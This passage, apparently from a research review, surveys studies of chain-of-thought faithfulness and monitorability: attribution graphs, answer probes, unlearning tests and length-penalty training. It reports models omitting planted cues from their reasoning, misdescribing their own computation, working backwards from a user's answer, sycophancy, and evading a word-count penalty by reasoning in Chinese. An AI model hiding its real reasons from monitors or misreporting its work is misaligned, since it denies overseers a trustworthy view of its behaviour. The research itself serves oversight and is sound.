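Xiong and colleagues studied this pattern by training two small models on different kinds of problems. Over the first 300 training steps, the monitorability score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.06 to 0.17, least for science problems and most for tasks that require following explicit instructions. Over the next 500 steps, the change ranged from −0.04 to 0.09. The early figures somewhat overstate the gains, because each uses the best result from that stretch of training. Training on science problems also made one model less monitorable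 on code.

They attribute the gains mainly to less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, not to the answer depending more on the chain. If that is right, a model like B could become easier to monitor because it mentions the teacher's remark more often, even though its answer still doesn't depend on the arithmetic it writes out.

Extra length doesn't guarantee better monitoring either. *Monitorability Is Trainable* tested models that were rewarded simply for writing longer chains. In one setting, this worked about as well as training aimed directly at monitorability. But on programming exercises, the monitor caught only about a tenth as many cases from the length-rewarded models as from the models trained for monitorability, even though their chains had the same average length. Xiong and colleagues likewise found that allowing longer chains during training could limit monitorability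 even as accuracy improved.

### Explaining the computation and predicting the behaviour

Mayne and colleagues called their paper a positive case for faithfulness, while Barez and colleagues argue that chain of thought is not explainability. Noah Siegel of Google DeepMind co-wrote both papers.

Barez and colleagues hold that an explanation should account for why and how the model produced its output. It must be a correct causal model of the computation, but it need not include every internal operation. Like Jia and colleagues, they require the chain to be necessary and complete. They also require every step to affect the answer and the reasoning to be sound. Requiring soundness is awkward, as they partly concede, because a model can reason badly and report that reasoning accurately.

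They doubt that chains can meet this standard because a transformer works along many paths at once, and a written chain can follow only one. Asked for 24 ÷ 3, a model may recall the answer as a fact, recognise 24 as a multiple of 8 and carry out the division in parallel. They also worry about how people use chains. They had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 recent papers about chain-of-thought methods, and found that 21.7% relied on the chain as an account of the model's internal computation. The share was 40% among medical papers, though there were only 35 of them.

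An explanation can help an observer predict a model's answers even if it is wrong about how the model computes them. Barez and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by looking up the approximate sum of two numbers of that size. When asked how it did the sum, it described adding the digits and carrying the one. Someone who believed this explanation would still correctly predict its answers to similar sums.

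Model B, which follows the maths teacher, shows when such predictions fail. Suppose a predictor reads B's arithmetic about 91 and then guesses B's answer about 87, which the teacher also correctly says isn't prime. The predictor will guess "not prime" and be right. If the related question is about 91 again, but the teacher now calls it prime, the predictor will make the same guess and be wrong. The NSG therefore depends on whether the researcher's related questions vary what the chain leaves out. Zaman and Srivastava, in their reply to Barez and colleagues, also accept that a chain can be good enough for prediction and still omit a planted cue.

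The two standards are connected, because Barez and colleagues wrote in the first version of their paper that complete reasons would let people predict the model's behaviour. Mayne and colleagues' experiment tests whether explanations do this. An explanation that fails the test is probably missing something important, but one that passes may still omit a cause that happened not to vary. By this reasoning, the gap between scores of about 35% and ceilings of 78% and 91% supports Barez and colleagues, while the positive scores support Mayne and colleagues' claim that explanations are worth reading.

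In practice, the two groups recommend similar things. Barez and colleagues would keep using chains for monitoring, which needs only some sign of bad intent in the text, but they ask for causal tests before anyone treats a chain as an explanation. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that unfaithful explanations are widespread and that an average score does not guarantee anything about the worst case.

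Researchers disagree about what successful prediction proves. Mayne and colleagues define a perfect NSG as perfect faithfulness, and they treat the predictive advantage of a model's own explanations as evidence that those explanations reveal its real criteria. Under Barez and colleagues' definition, even a perfect score would not establish how the model reached its answers. They describe a hypothetical medical model that copies a diagnosis from a similar case in its training data and justifies it with textbook medicine. A doctor could check that reasoning and would often predict the model's next diagnosis correctly. The prediction would fail for a patient who resembles one of the copied cases but has symptoms that the textbook associates with a different disease.

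## What does a model's internal activity show about its written reasoning?

If the textbook and the copied case lead to the same diagnosis, a doctor can't tell from the medical model's answers which one it is using. Researchers with access to the model's hidden states can look for the difference there, but each hidden state is thousands of unlabelled numbers, and every method of interpreting them relies on assumptions that can be wrong.

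### Two routes to 95

The addition example that Barez and colleagues cite comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The paper found that the model used two routes in parallel. One made a rough estimate, adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 to get about 92. The other used only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. Together these give 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

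The last-digit route uses a memorised table of one-digit sums, and the entry for 6 + 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model write the year 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the team replaced that entry with the one for 9 + 9, the model wrote 1998.

Lindsey and colleagues also analysed the longer conversation in which Haiku claimed to have carried the 1, and found the same two routes. They suggest that a model learns to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training data, and learns to add by a separate process, so its explanation needn't match how it adds.

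Haiku gave its explanation after a one-word answer, so the explanation can't have contributed to that answer. If it had written "6 + 9 = 15, carry the 1" first, it might have used those digits. The example shows that a model can be wrong about its own method, but not how often reasoning written before an answer misdescribes that method.

### How researchers build an attribution graph

Lindsey and colleagues found these routes by drawing attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how parts of a model contribute to one output token. A single artificial neuron usually responds to many unrelated things, so the team first has to translate the model's activity into features, which are patterns that respond to something recognisable, such as the word "Dallas" or a sum ending in 5. The procedure has five steps:

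1. Train a second network to reproduce the output of the model's feed-forward layers, using 30 million features of which only a few are active at a time.
2. Run a prompt. Keep the original model's attention patterns, and add an "error node" wherever the second network's output differs from the original's.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the output token, and draw these contributions as arrows.
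4. Remove the weak contributions, then label the features and group similar ones by hand.
5. Suppress or swap groups of features in the original model and check that the output changes as the graph predicts.

For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph showed a route from Dallas to Texas to Austin. When the team replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also showed a direct route from Dallas to Austin, and the team found several routes for almost every prompt they studied.

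A graph describes the second network, which is why the fifth step matters. The error nodes stand for unexplained activity. The graphs also show what information attention moved but not why. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) later worked on this gap in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and say that even these successes captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. Each graph covers one output token, so a chain of a thousand tokens would need a thousand graphs.

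### Working backwards from the user's answer

The same team also used graphs to study written reasoning. In one problem, Haiku needed the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it computing the square root of 64, as its text implied. Two other problems required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't calculate directly. In one, it claimed to have used a calculator, though it had none, and the graph contained no sign of a calculation. The team couldn't rule out that their method had missed one.

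In the cosine problem, the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, which makes the final answer 4 and appears to confirm the user's work. According to the graph, the model had taken the 4 from the prompt and divided it by 5 to find the cosine that would give that answer. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the team changed the user's suggested answer, Haiku's reasoning ended at the new answer. In the square-root problem, the suggestion did not affect the result.

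Model B could produce its arithmetic about 91 in this way. The 0.8 might pass a necessity test, because the model could have read it back and multiplied it by 5 to get its final answer. The step would then have helped produce the answer, even though the model had derived the 0.8 from that answer.

Lindsey and colleagues describe the example as somewhat artificial, and they had a clear guess about the result beforehand. Their graphs also didn't show why Haiku relied on the user's answer at all, because that depended on attention.

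### Reading the answer before the model writes it

A probe is a small classifier trained to read one piece of information from a model's hidden states, and it takes much less compute. To build a probe for the answer, researchers collect many chains on multiple-choice questions, record the hidden states, and train the classifier to predict which option the model finally chose. They can then run it on the first part of a new chain to see whether it can already predict the answer.

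Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, did this with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The simplest kind of probe, which looks at the hidden state of a single token, did little better than chance, probably because few tokens in a long chain hold the answer. The team therefore used attention probes, which combine evidence from all the tokens so far:

score for an option = sum over tokens of (weight of the token × its evidence for that option)

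The probe learns both which tokens to weight and what counts as evidence. The team compared it with two other ways of finding the answer partway through a chain. One was forced answering, which works like Lanham and colleagues' truncation test. The other was a monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the same part of the chain and reported which answer, if any, the text had indicated.

On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probe and forced answering were highly accurate almost from the start of the chain, while the monitor became accurate much later. On GPQA-Diamond, a harder 198-question subset of GPQA, all three began near chance and improved gradually. The team scored the difference by comparing how fast each method's accuracy rose along the chain. A score near zero means that the answer became apparent in the text at about the same rate as it became readable inside the model.

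| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The pattern fits the serial-depth argument, since a model that can recall an answer doesn't need to work it out in text. But GPT-OSS still had a sizeable gap on the hard questions. Because the score compares rates, it would be zero even if the probe stayed ahead of the monitor by a constant margin.

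How early the answer could be read from a model's internal activity also depended on the model's size. The team repeated the MMLU test on smaller models trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. The answer was readable early in the full R1, but in the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, it was barely readable at the start and became readable mainly in the second half of the chain. Lanham and colleagues had similarly found that larger models depended less on their chains.

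Boppana and colleagues call text "performative" if the model writes as though it is still working out an answer it is already sure of. In one case, R1 had to identify a term from history. The probe predicted the final answer with over 90% confidence before the model had written anything. Its confidence stayed the same while the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times.

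On 215 of 522 MMLU questions, the probe started at 90% confidence or more and stayed there. In those chains, about 2.0% of steps were reconsiderations, realisations or backtracking, compared with 4.5% in the others. Such steps were therefore less than half as common in the high-confidence chains, a weaker pattern than the abstract's claim that they occur "almost exclusively" where the model's internal belief shifts a lot. The steps also didn't reliably coincide with shifts in the probe's confidence. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were twice as common just after a shift. For GPT-OSS, such steps tended to come before a shift, and the results changed with the size of the window.

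*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) applies a related measure to more models. Across nine models and seven sets of problems, when a model committed to an answer internally matched when the answer appeared in the text on only 61.9% of steps.

### Removing a step from the model's memory

Probes show what is in a model's hidden states but don't change them. Lanham and colleagues tested whether a written step matters by corrupting it in the text, but a model can still use the original fact if it is stored in the weights, the numbers set during training. In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025), Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues therefore tried to remove the fact from the weights.

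Researchers asked a model each question twice, once for a direct answer and once with a reasoning chain, and kept the question if the answers agreed. They then took one sentence of the chain and trained the model to assign lower probability to its nouns, verbs, adjectives and numbers in that context, while preserving the model's predictions on sentences from other chains. Then they asked for a direct answer again. If the answer changed, they concluded that the model had been relying on the sentence's content. They tested every sentence separately this way, and counted a chain as faithful if unlearning at least one sentence changed the answer.

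The team tested four models with 8 billion parameters or fewer on five sets of questions. The share of faithful chains ranged from 22.2% for Phi-3 on StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that need several facts) to 85.7% for the 3-billion-parameter Llama on TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions). In 15 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, unlearning changed more answers than inserting a mistake into the text. People's judgements of how well a step supported the answer correlated only weakly with the step's measured effect (r = 0.15), which is more evidence that readers can't pick out the important steps.

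Retraining a model could change its answers for other reasons. To check this, Tutek and colleagues asked the model 20 unrelated questions after each round of unlearning. On average, about 95–99% of the answers stayed the same. But even rare changes can add up, because each chain is tested many times. A five-sentence chain with five rounds of unlearning per sentence gives the answer 25 chances to change. If each round had an independent 1% chance of changing the answer by accident, about 22% of such chains would count as faithful for that reason alone.

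*Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* (Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers repeated the test on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but in one version they had the model unlearn an irrelevant sentence in place of each real one. Unlearning the real sentences changed the answer on 36.3% of questions, while unlearning the irrelevant ones changed it on 22.1%. In one example, the model had correctly chosen eyeglasses as an object that refracts light. Unlearning the sentence about eyeglasses changed its answer, but so did unlearning a sentence about how long something takes to decompose.

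Subtracting the result for irrelevant sentences leaves about 14 percentage points, so the original test probably overestimates faithfulness. The test also keeps only questions where the direct and chain-based answers agree. This excludes every case in which the chain changed the answer, and no correction can fix that. Because the final answer is always a direct one, the test shows whether the chain mentions facts the model relies on when it answers directly, but not whether the model uses the chain when it writes one.

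### Comparing the concepts behind two answers

A method from September 2026 also compares direct and chain-based answers, but does so inside the hidden states. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a hidden state as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. They treat each entry as a concept. They recorded the hidden state at the point where the model gives its answer, once without a chain and once after one, and listed the concepts active in both. They then removed these shared concepts from the direct run and measured the effect:

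effect = probability of the answer before removal − probability after removal

A large effect means the two ways of answering share concepts that the direct answer depends on. The team tested five models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, again keeping only the questions where both answers agreed.

Removing the shared concepts sharply reduced the probability of the answer, almost as much as removing the same number of the most active concepts. Removing random other concepts had almost no effect. These controls make it unlikely that the reduction came merely from altering the hidden state. However, the amount of overlap barely predicted the size of the effect. Questions with above-median overlap had an above-median effect 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

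The effect also varied by layer, which a single faithfulness score for a model would hide. It usually peaked in the middle-to-late layers, such as layer 31 of 42 in the larger Gemma model, and in Llama-3.1-8B it could differ by 0.3 between neighbouring layers.

Wang and colleagues treat a large effect as evidence of faithfulness, but a model like B could also show one. If it follows the teacher with or without a chain, the teacher's remark is likely to be among the shared concepts, and removing it would lower the probability of the answer. The formula doesn't measure whether the chain mentions those concepts, and the team found that it sometimes doesn't. A large effect would also be expected if the chain were unnecessary and the model reached its answer the same way with or without it. This may be why the larger models in a family tended to do better on this test, although other studies find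 that they depend less on their chains.

### Following the hidden states along the chain

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* examines only the moment of the answer. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that follows the hidden states from the beginning of the chain to the end. It uses a Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change in a hidden state would affect what the model goes on to write. The lens turns each state into a list of the words it makes more likely.

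The team took pairs of chains for the same question, one labelled faithful and one unfaithful. They divided each chain into five parts and looked for words that distinguished the faithful chains in each part and at each layer. On one benchmark, these included "text", "provided", "statement" and "assess". For a new chain, they measured how closely its hidden states matched the distinguishing words and how the match changed between layers and along the chain, then trained a simple classifier on these measurements.

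Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful chains, so guessing gives 0.5. Over five sets of chains, the method averaged a balanced accuracy of 0.749 with one model's hidden states and 0.737 with another's. The best existing methods, including probes, reached 0.655 and 0.644. Judge models that read only the text did little better than guessing on average, but they were small, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

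The hidden states often came from a different model than the one that wrote the chain. The team took chains from more than a dozen sources, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, fed them through Llama-3.1-8B or Qwen3-4B, and recorded how that model processed the finished text. These recordings can't show whether Gemini's answer was already fixed before it began to write.

The labels suggest that the classifier may instead be detecting features of the text. The method did best on BonaFide (0.852 and 0.884), a set of chains by models that followed a misleading hint. BonaFide counts a chain as faithful if its text acknowledges the hint, and a small model reading that text could plausibly represent the acknowledgement in its hidden states. Expert annotators labelled the other four sets, and they couldn't see the computation either.

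The classifier also lost some accuracy on unfamiliar material. The team reports that it kept 88–90% of its balanced accuracy when trained on one of those four sets and tested on another. Its usual score on these sets is roughly 0.72, and 89% of that is 0.64. Guessing would score 0.5, so the classifier lost about a third of its advantage over guessing. Wang, He and colleagues say that people should treat its output as a diagnostic aid, not as a true account of the model's behaviour.

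### What an early answer proves

The rest of a chain may still matter after an answer becomes readable, although the history example might suggest it is only for show. In another of Boppana and colleagues' examples, R1 had to work out what a line of code prints in Python 3. At first the probe favoured the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as the model considered the options. At step 38, the model turned to the differences between the two versions, and both the text and the probe then switched to the correct answer.

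The probes were well calibrated, so one that is 90% confident should be wrong about one time in ten, and in those cases the later text may change the outcome. When the team stopped R1's chains on MMLU once the probe reached 95% confidence, R1 kept 97% of its accuracy and used 80% fewer tokens. Most of the later text was therefore unnecessary for getting these questions right.

Later steps may serve a purpose even when the answer never changes. Suppose a model is fairly sure of an answer and rechecks its arithmetic. If it finds no mistake, the probe's reading stays flat, just as it would if the model had ignored the check. But the check might have changed the answer if there had been a mistake. Resampling has the same limitation, since a step that always succeeds has no measurable advantage.

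A probe can also find information that the model isn't using. Forced answering helps because the model itself has to produce the answer, but it interrupts the chain and gives the model a few extra passes to work one out. A probe's failure also doesn't prove that the model hasn't settled on an answer. Boppana and colleagues trained their probes mainly on MMLU, and on harder questions a model might represent its answer in a way those probes can't read. For R1 on GPQA-Diamond, the probe and forced answering gave almost the same result, which makes this problem less likely.

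To show that later steps don't affect the answer, researchers have to change those steps, or the hidden states behind them, and check whether the answer stays the same. *Bypassing the Rationale* describes a test that replaces the hidden states of the chain's tokens and compares the damage with that from matched control replacements. The controls are essential, as the sentence about decomposition showed. Even careful interventions can mislead, because they may push a model into states it would never reach on its own. For example, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to negative multiples of their normal values.

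Suppose a probe detects the answer "not prime" in a model's activations before the model has written a line about 91. The model could be B, whose answer comes from the teacher's remark, or A, with an early correct guess that its written reasoning will then check. To tell them apart, a researcher could suppress the features for the teacher's remark and, in a separate test, alter the line "7 × 13 = 91", then see which intervention changes the answer.

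## Does training for shorter reasoning make it less faithful?

Developers usually shorten reasoning chains by changing the reward during reinforcement learning so that short chains receive a higher reward than long ones, and the model learns what to leave out. For example, *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes about 400 steps of such training for a reasoning model from the South Korean company Naver.

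Training for shorter reasoning may lead a model to leave out its real reasons. *Monitorability Is Trainable* points out that a reward for short, correct answers can discard information that only a monitor needs. A model that follows the maths teacher's remark about 91 can save a dozen tokens by not mentioning it, and loses no reward if the answer stays the same. *Open Weight Training Practices and Implications for CoT*, a forum essay, suggests that length control may also push models into dense text that people struggle to understand.

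Training for shorter reasoning might instead remove only padding. Anthropic found that chains that didn't mention a hint the model had used were longer than chains that did. This gives the idea some support, although harder questions could explain the difference.

### Three ways to reward short chains

The simplest kind of length pressure is a hard cutoff. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ThinkPrune*, discard everything a model writes after a limit of L tokens and score what remains:

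reward = 1 if a correct answer appears within the first L tokens, otherwise 0

With a limit of 4,000 tokens, a correct answer that ends at token 3,900 gets the full reward, and one that ends at token 4,100 gets none. Shortening a chain that is already well under the limit doesn't increase the reward.

The team lowered the limit in stages, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. On four sets of maths problems, the average response of a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output fell from 10,355 tokens to 3,574, while its accuracy rose slightly, from 56.8% to 57.4%. Responses from the larger QwQ-32B became roughly half as long, and its accuracy fell by about three percentage points.

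Hou and colleagues also counted certain phrases in the small model's chains. Per thousand tokens, hesitation and self-correction became much rarer and self-checks slightly rarer, while words associated with calculation became a little more common. They conclude that the model kept its core reasoning and dropped what was redundant. But expressions of doubt and self-checks were among the steps that most often changed the answer in the resampling experiments, so counting phrases can't show that the dropped ones were redundant.

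A second method gives the model a target. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, add an instruction such as "Think for 1,000 tokens" to each prompt and penalise any departure from it:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |target length − actual length|

If the target is 1,000 tokens, a correct answer that takes 1,500 gets a reward of 1 − 0.0003 × 500, or 0.85. A correct answer that takes 500 tokens also gets 0.85, because the formula penalises chains that are too short as well as those that are too long. The user gets short reasoning by asking for a small number of tokens. Aggarwal and Welleck trained their model on maths with targets between 100 and 4,000 tokens. The trained model missed the target by about 3% on average in maths and by 20–40% on other kinds of questions. A variant called L1-Max treats the target as an upper limit and rewards the model for staying below it. Naver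 used both versions.

Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, instead compare each attempt at a problem with the model's other attempts at the same problem. The length score for a correct answer is:

length score = 0.5 − (length − shortest length) ÷ (longest length − shortest length)

Suppose the model makes three correct attempts, of 200, 600 and 1,000 tokens. The shortest scores 0.5 − 0 ÷ 800, or +0.5. The middle one scores 0.5 − 400 ÷ 800, or 0, and the longest scores 0.5 − 800 ÷ 800, or −0.5. Training multiplies this score by a chosen weight and adds it to the reward for a correct answer. Wrong answers get no bonus for being short, so three wrong attempts of the same lengths would score 0, 0 and −0.5.

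This group reward keeps favoring shorter attempts, however short they already are. If training shortens the attempts to 100, 150 and 200 tokens, a 200-token attempt that once earned the best score will earn the worst.

All three formulas depend only on the final answer and the number of tokens. Model A gets its answer about 91 from the arithmetic and model B gets it from the teacher, but they would earn the same reward for the same chain. Any effect on faithfulness is therefore a side effect of the training, and researchers have to measure it.

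### Fifteen shortened models

In October 2026, Lewis-Lim and colleagues made the most thorough comparison. They trained three open reasoning models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Olmo3-7B) on about 2,200 competition maths problems, separately with each of the three rewards. They tested the L1 models with targets of 512, 1,000 and 3,000 tokens, giving five settings per model and 15 in all.

To measure faithfulness, they used simulatability gain, the share of a predictor's errors that reading the chain removes. The questions came from the seven datasets that Mayne and colleagues had used, and three other open models acted as predictors. These are the gains before and after training:

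| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Olmo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8% | 32.7% | 38.4% |
| Hard cutoff | 29.6% | 29.0% | 38.5% |
| Group reward | 33.1% | 23.0% | 29.7% |
| L1, 512-token target | 30.6% | 24.6% | 21.5% |
| L1, 1,000-token target | 26.4% | 24.3% | 21.3% |
| L1, 3,000-token target | 25.3% | 26.4% | 20.3% |

The gain fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. The largest drops, of almost half, were all on Olmo3-7B with L1. But some models' chains became much shorter without becoming less faithful by this measure. The hard cutoff shortened Qwen3-8B's chains by 42% with no significant change in the gain, and the group reward shortened them by 65% while the gain rose by about three points. The information a predictor needs can evidently fit into far fewer tokens than these models normally write.

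Simulatability gain sometimes fell even when the chains kept most of their length. With a 3,000-token target, Qwen3-4B's chains on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the general-knowledge test MMLU, shortened only from 2,221 tokens to 2,032, but the model's simulatability gain fell by about six points.

L1 training also made the models worse at their tasks, which complicates the comparison. Olmo3-7B's accuracy on a set of competition maths problems fell from 92% to between 67% and 71%, depending on the length target. It also largely failed to follow the target, averaging 1,231 tokens on those problems when the prompt asked for 512 and 1,422 when it asked for 3,000. Aggarwal and Welleck's own model scored only about one point below a comparable model without length control. Olmo's large losses may therefore be due more to a training run that went badly than to short chains.

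The result for Qwen3-4B with the group reward is harder to dismiss. Its accuracy on the same maths problems barely changed, from 89% to 90%, but after training its chains on the prediction tasks were 75% shorter and its simulatability gain had fallen by almost ten points.

### Less consistent answers

Lewis-Lim and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the models answering less consistently. They asked each model every related question ten times and recorded how often it gave its most common answer. Before training, the three models did so 89–92% of the time. In the settings where simulatability gain fell, this consistency fell by one to nine percentage points.

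Less consistent answers lower the ceiling on simulatability gain. For Qwen3-4B with the group reward, the ceiling fell from 64.0% to 49.2%. The original model's gain of 32.7% was 51% of its ceiling. At the same 51%, the trained model's gain would have been about 25%, which is 7.6 points lower. The lower ceiling therefore accounts for about 80% of the actual loss, and a less informative chain could account for the rest.

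By this calculation, inconsistency explains more than half of the loss in eight of the 11 settings where the gain fell. The main exceptions are Qwen3-4B with L1 targets of 512 and 1,000 tokens, where it explains about a quarter. In those two cases, the chains themselves seem to have become less informative.

Across all 15 settings, the change in simulatability gain correlated more strongly with the change in consistency (0.87) than with the change in length (0.46). The correlation with consistency is partly built into the measure, because consistency limits how high the gain can go. The weaker correlation with length is more informative. After training with the group reward, Qwen3-8B wrote chains of about 350 tokens and its gain rose. Olmo3-7B with a 3,000-token L1 target wrote chains nearly three times as long, and its gain fell by 18 points.

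The diabetes questions show that a chain can become a worse guide to the model's answers even when its text changes little. Before training, Olmo3-7B classified every patient with a diabetic glucose level as having diabetes and 99% of the others as not having it. Its chains named glucose as the deciding factor, so a predictor could work out the rule from reading one.

After L1 training with a 1,000-token target, the model answered yes in 91% of runs for patients with diabetic glucose levels, about half for those with prediabetic levels, and a quarter for those with normal levels. Its consistency fell from 99.4% to 83.5%, and its simulatability gain fell from 76.7% to 11.8%. The model still presented prediabetic glucose as the main risk factor in its chains, but its answers no longer reliably matched that reasoning.

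Simulatability can fall like this even if the chains are as accurate as before, because it measures how well a chain predicts the model's other answers. Suppose glucose leads the model to answer yes on one run, and the patient's age leads it to answer no on the next. Each chain could accurately report what decided its own answer without predicting the other answer. Most of what these models lost was predictability. The loss matters either way to the doctor who wants to know what the model would say about a similar patient.

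Consistency rose on some tasks instead of falling. On questions about whether a bank's customer would accept an offer, L1 training raised Qwen3-4B's consistency from 74.7% to 83–85% and its simulatability gain by around 20 points. Qwen3-8B improved in the same way on questions about breast cancer recurrence.

The chains did get worse in one respect that inconsistency doesn't explain. Before training, reading the chain made predictors slightly less accurate when the model gave different answers to the two related questions. After training, reading it lowered their accuracy by a further 3–8 percentage points in 10 of the 15 settings. Readers most need the chain in these cases, because the difference between the two questions changed the model's answer.

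Length training can change a model's behaviour in other ways too. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, tested shortened models on harmful requests. A classifier rated 68.8% of the original Qwen3-8B's responses as safe, but only 58–59% of the responses from the L1 versions. Adding "Be concise." to the original model's instructions lowered its share of safe responses to 63.0%. The L1 versions did slightly better than the original on questions in many languages and at recognising questions that the supplied text couldn't answer. A developer who shortens a model's reasoning may therefore also change the answers that the reasoning is meant to explain.

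### Can a monitor still see the cue?

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also used the 0-to-1 monitorability score from Guan's team to test whether a monitor could still detect a planted cue's influence.

The first test was for sycophancy, or fitting an answer to what the user wants to hear. It used the FACE-Eval prompts, which reveal the user's views. Some of the trained models wrote chains up to 70% shorter than they had before training, but none scored more than 0.08 below its original score. Even the shortest chains usually began by summarising the user's profile and then related the answer to it. In one, the model reasoned that "since Greg is left leaning," he might stress the drawbacks of aggressive export controls.

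The second test used 150 multiple-choice medical questions, each with an added sentence claiming either that most of the model's colleagues believed a particular wrong answer or that doctors most frequently made that diagnosis. Most of the trained models' scores fell by 0.1 or less, but all three models trained with a 512-token L1 target fell by more than 0.2. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 0.87 to 0.62.

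Some of the shortened chains no longer mentioned the cue. One question described a 15-year-old who developed rigid muscles and a high temperature after surgery. The correct answer was the drug dantrolene, but the cue said that doctors most frequently chose cyproheptadine. Both the original Qwen3-8B and the version trained with a 512-token target followed the cue. The original model's reasoning cited the cue as the reason for its answer, while the 512-token version's reasoning gave only clinical reasons. Among responses that gave the cued answer, the monitor judged that the original model had ignored the cue in 6% of cases and the 512-token version in 40%.

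Other chains still mentioned the cue, but as confirmation of the model's answer. Qwen3-4B with a 512-token target wrote lines such as "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma (C) as the adverse effect", which presents the colleagues as agreeing with a conclusion the model reached by itself. The share of such cases rose from 11% to 37%. The researchers counted them as misses, but a monitor that flagged every mention of a cue would have caught more of them. Young's two scoring methods had disagreed about this kind of chain.

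Lack of room doesn't explain the loss of faithfulness well. One sentence is enough to acknowledge the influence of a colleague's opinion or Greg's politics. With a 512-token target, Olmo3-7B wrote longer medical chains than Qwen3-8B did after training with the hard cutoff, but Olmo3-7B scored 0.49 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.83. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that the loss depended more on how much training had shortened a model's chains relative to their original length (a correlation of 0.68).

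Relative length may not be the whole explanation either, and the way training shortens a chain may also matter. On MMLU-Redux, the group reward shortened Qwen3-4B's chains from 2,221 tokens to 490, and the 512-token target shortened them to 399. These are similar reductions, but the severe losses on the medical questions occurred only with the 512-token target. Accuracy also fell further with that target, from 87% to 79%, compared with 85% for the group reward.

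A model's monitorability score can stay steady while the model becomes less resistant to cues. The trained models were no more sycophantic than the originals, but some followed the medical cues more often. For Olmo3-7B, the claim about what doctors most frequently diagnose raised the probability of the cued answer by 25 percentage points before training and by 39 after training with the group reward.

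The score also relies on the optimistic estimate that Fu and colleagues criticise, which assumes the answers the monitor flags are ones the cue caused. The optimistic and pessimistic estimates are equal if the model never gives the cued answer without the cue, so the problem is probably smaller for the medical questions, where the cued answer is wrong, than for political questions with two defensible sides.

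### Experiments that disagree

Earlier findings were mixed. Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that in *Reasoning Under Pressure*, Matt MacDermott and colleagues (2025) penalised models for the number of words in their chains and found no consistent effect on monitorability. The models did avoid the penalty by reasoning in Chinese. Written Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so a simple word counter would probably have scored a long passage as very short. A user who reads only English couldn't follow this reasoning, though a monitor that reads Chinese still could.

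Max Kaufmann and colleagues (2026), by contrast, predicted that length penalties would reduce monitorability, and confirmed this on toy tasks where they penalized chains above a fixed length. Each of these two studies tested only one penalty, and neither measured simulatability. Lewis-Lim and colleagues later got different results from different rewards on the same model, so the two studies' findings don't necessarily contradict each other.

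A third experiment found that length pressure made chains more forthcoming. *Side Effects of Length Penalty in RL*, a forum post by Luc Feron and a co-author, used a reward from Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) × (1 − α × σ(z))

Here z is how many standard deviations longer an answer is than the average correct attempt at the same problem, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. With α at 0.4, correct answers of 200, 600 and 1,000 tokens would receive rewards of about 0.91, 0.80 and 0.69. A correct answer of any length receives a higher reward than a wrong one.

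The pair trained Qwen3-4B and an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model on maths with this reward, then ran a hint test on 5,000 MMLU questions. The more the training shortened a model's chains, the more often those chains cited the hint. The same was true of a 7-billion-parameter model trained by Arora and Zanette.

One possible explanation was that the original Qwen3-4B already credited the hint more often in short chains, and the trained model wrote more of them. To check this, the pair calculated how often the original model would have credited the hint if its chains had been as short as the trained model's. For the most heavily penalised version, the change in length left about 59% of the improvement unexplained, and they found no other convincing explanation for that portion.

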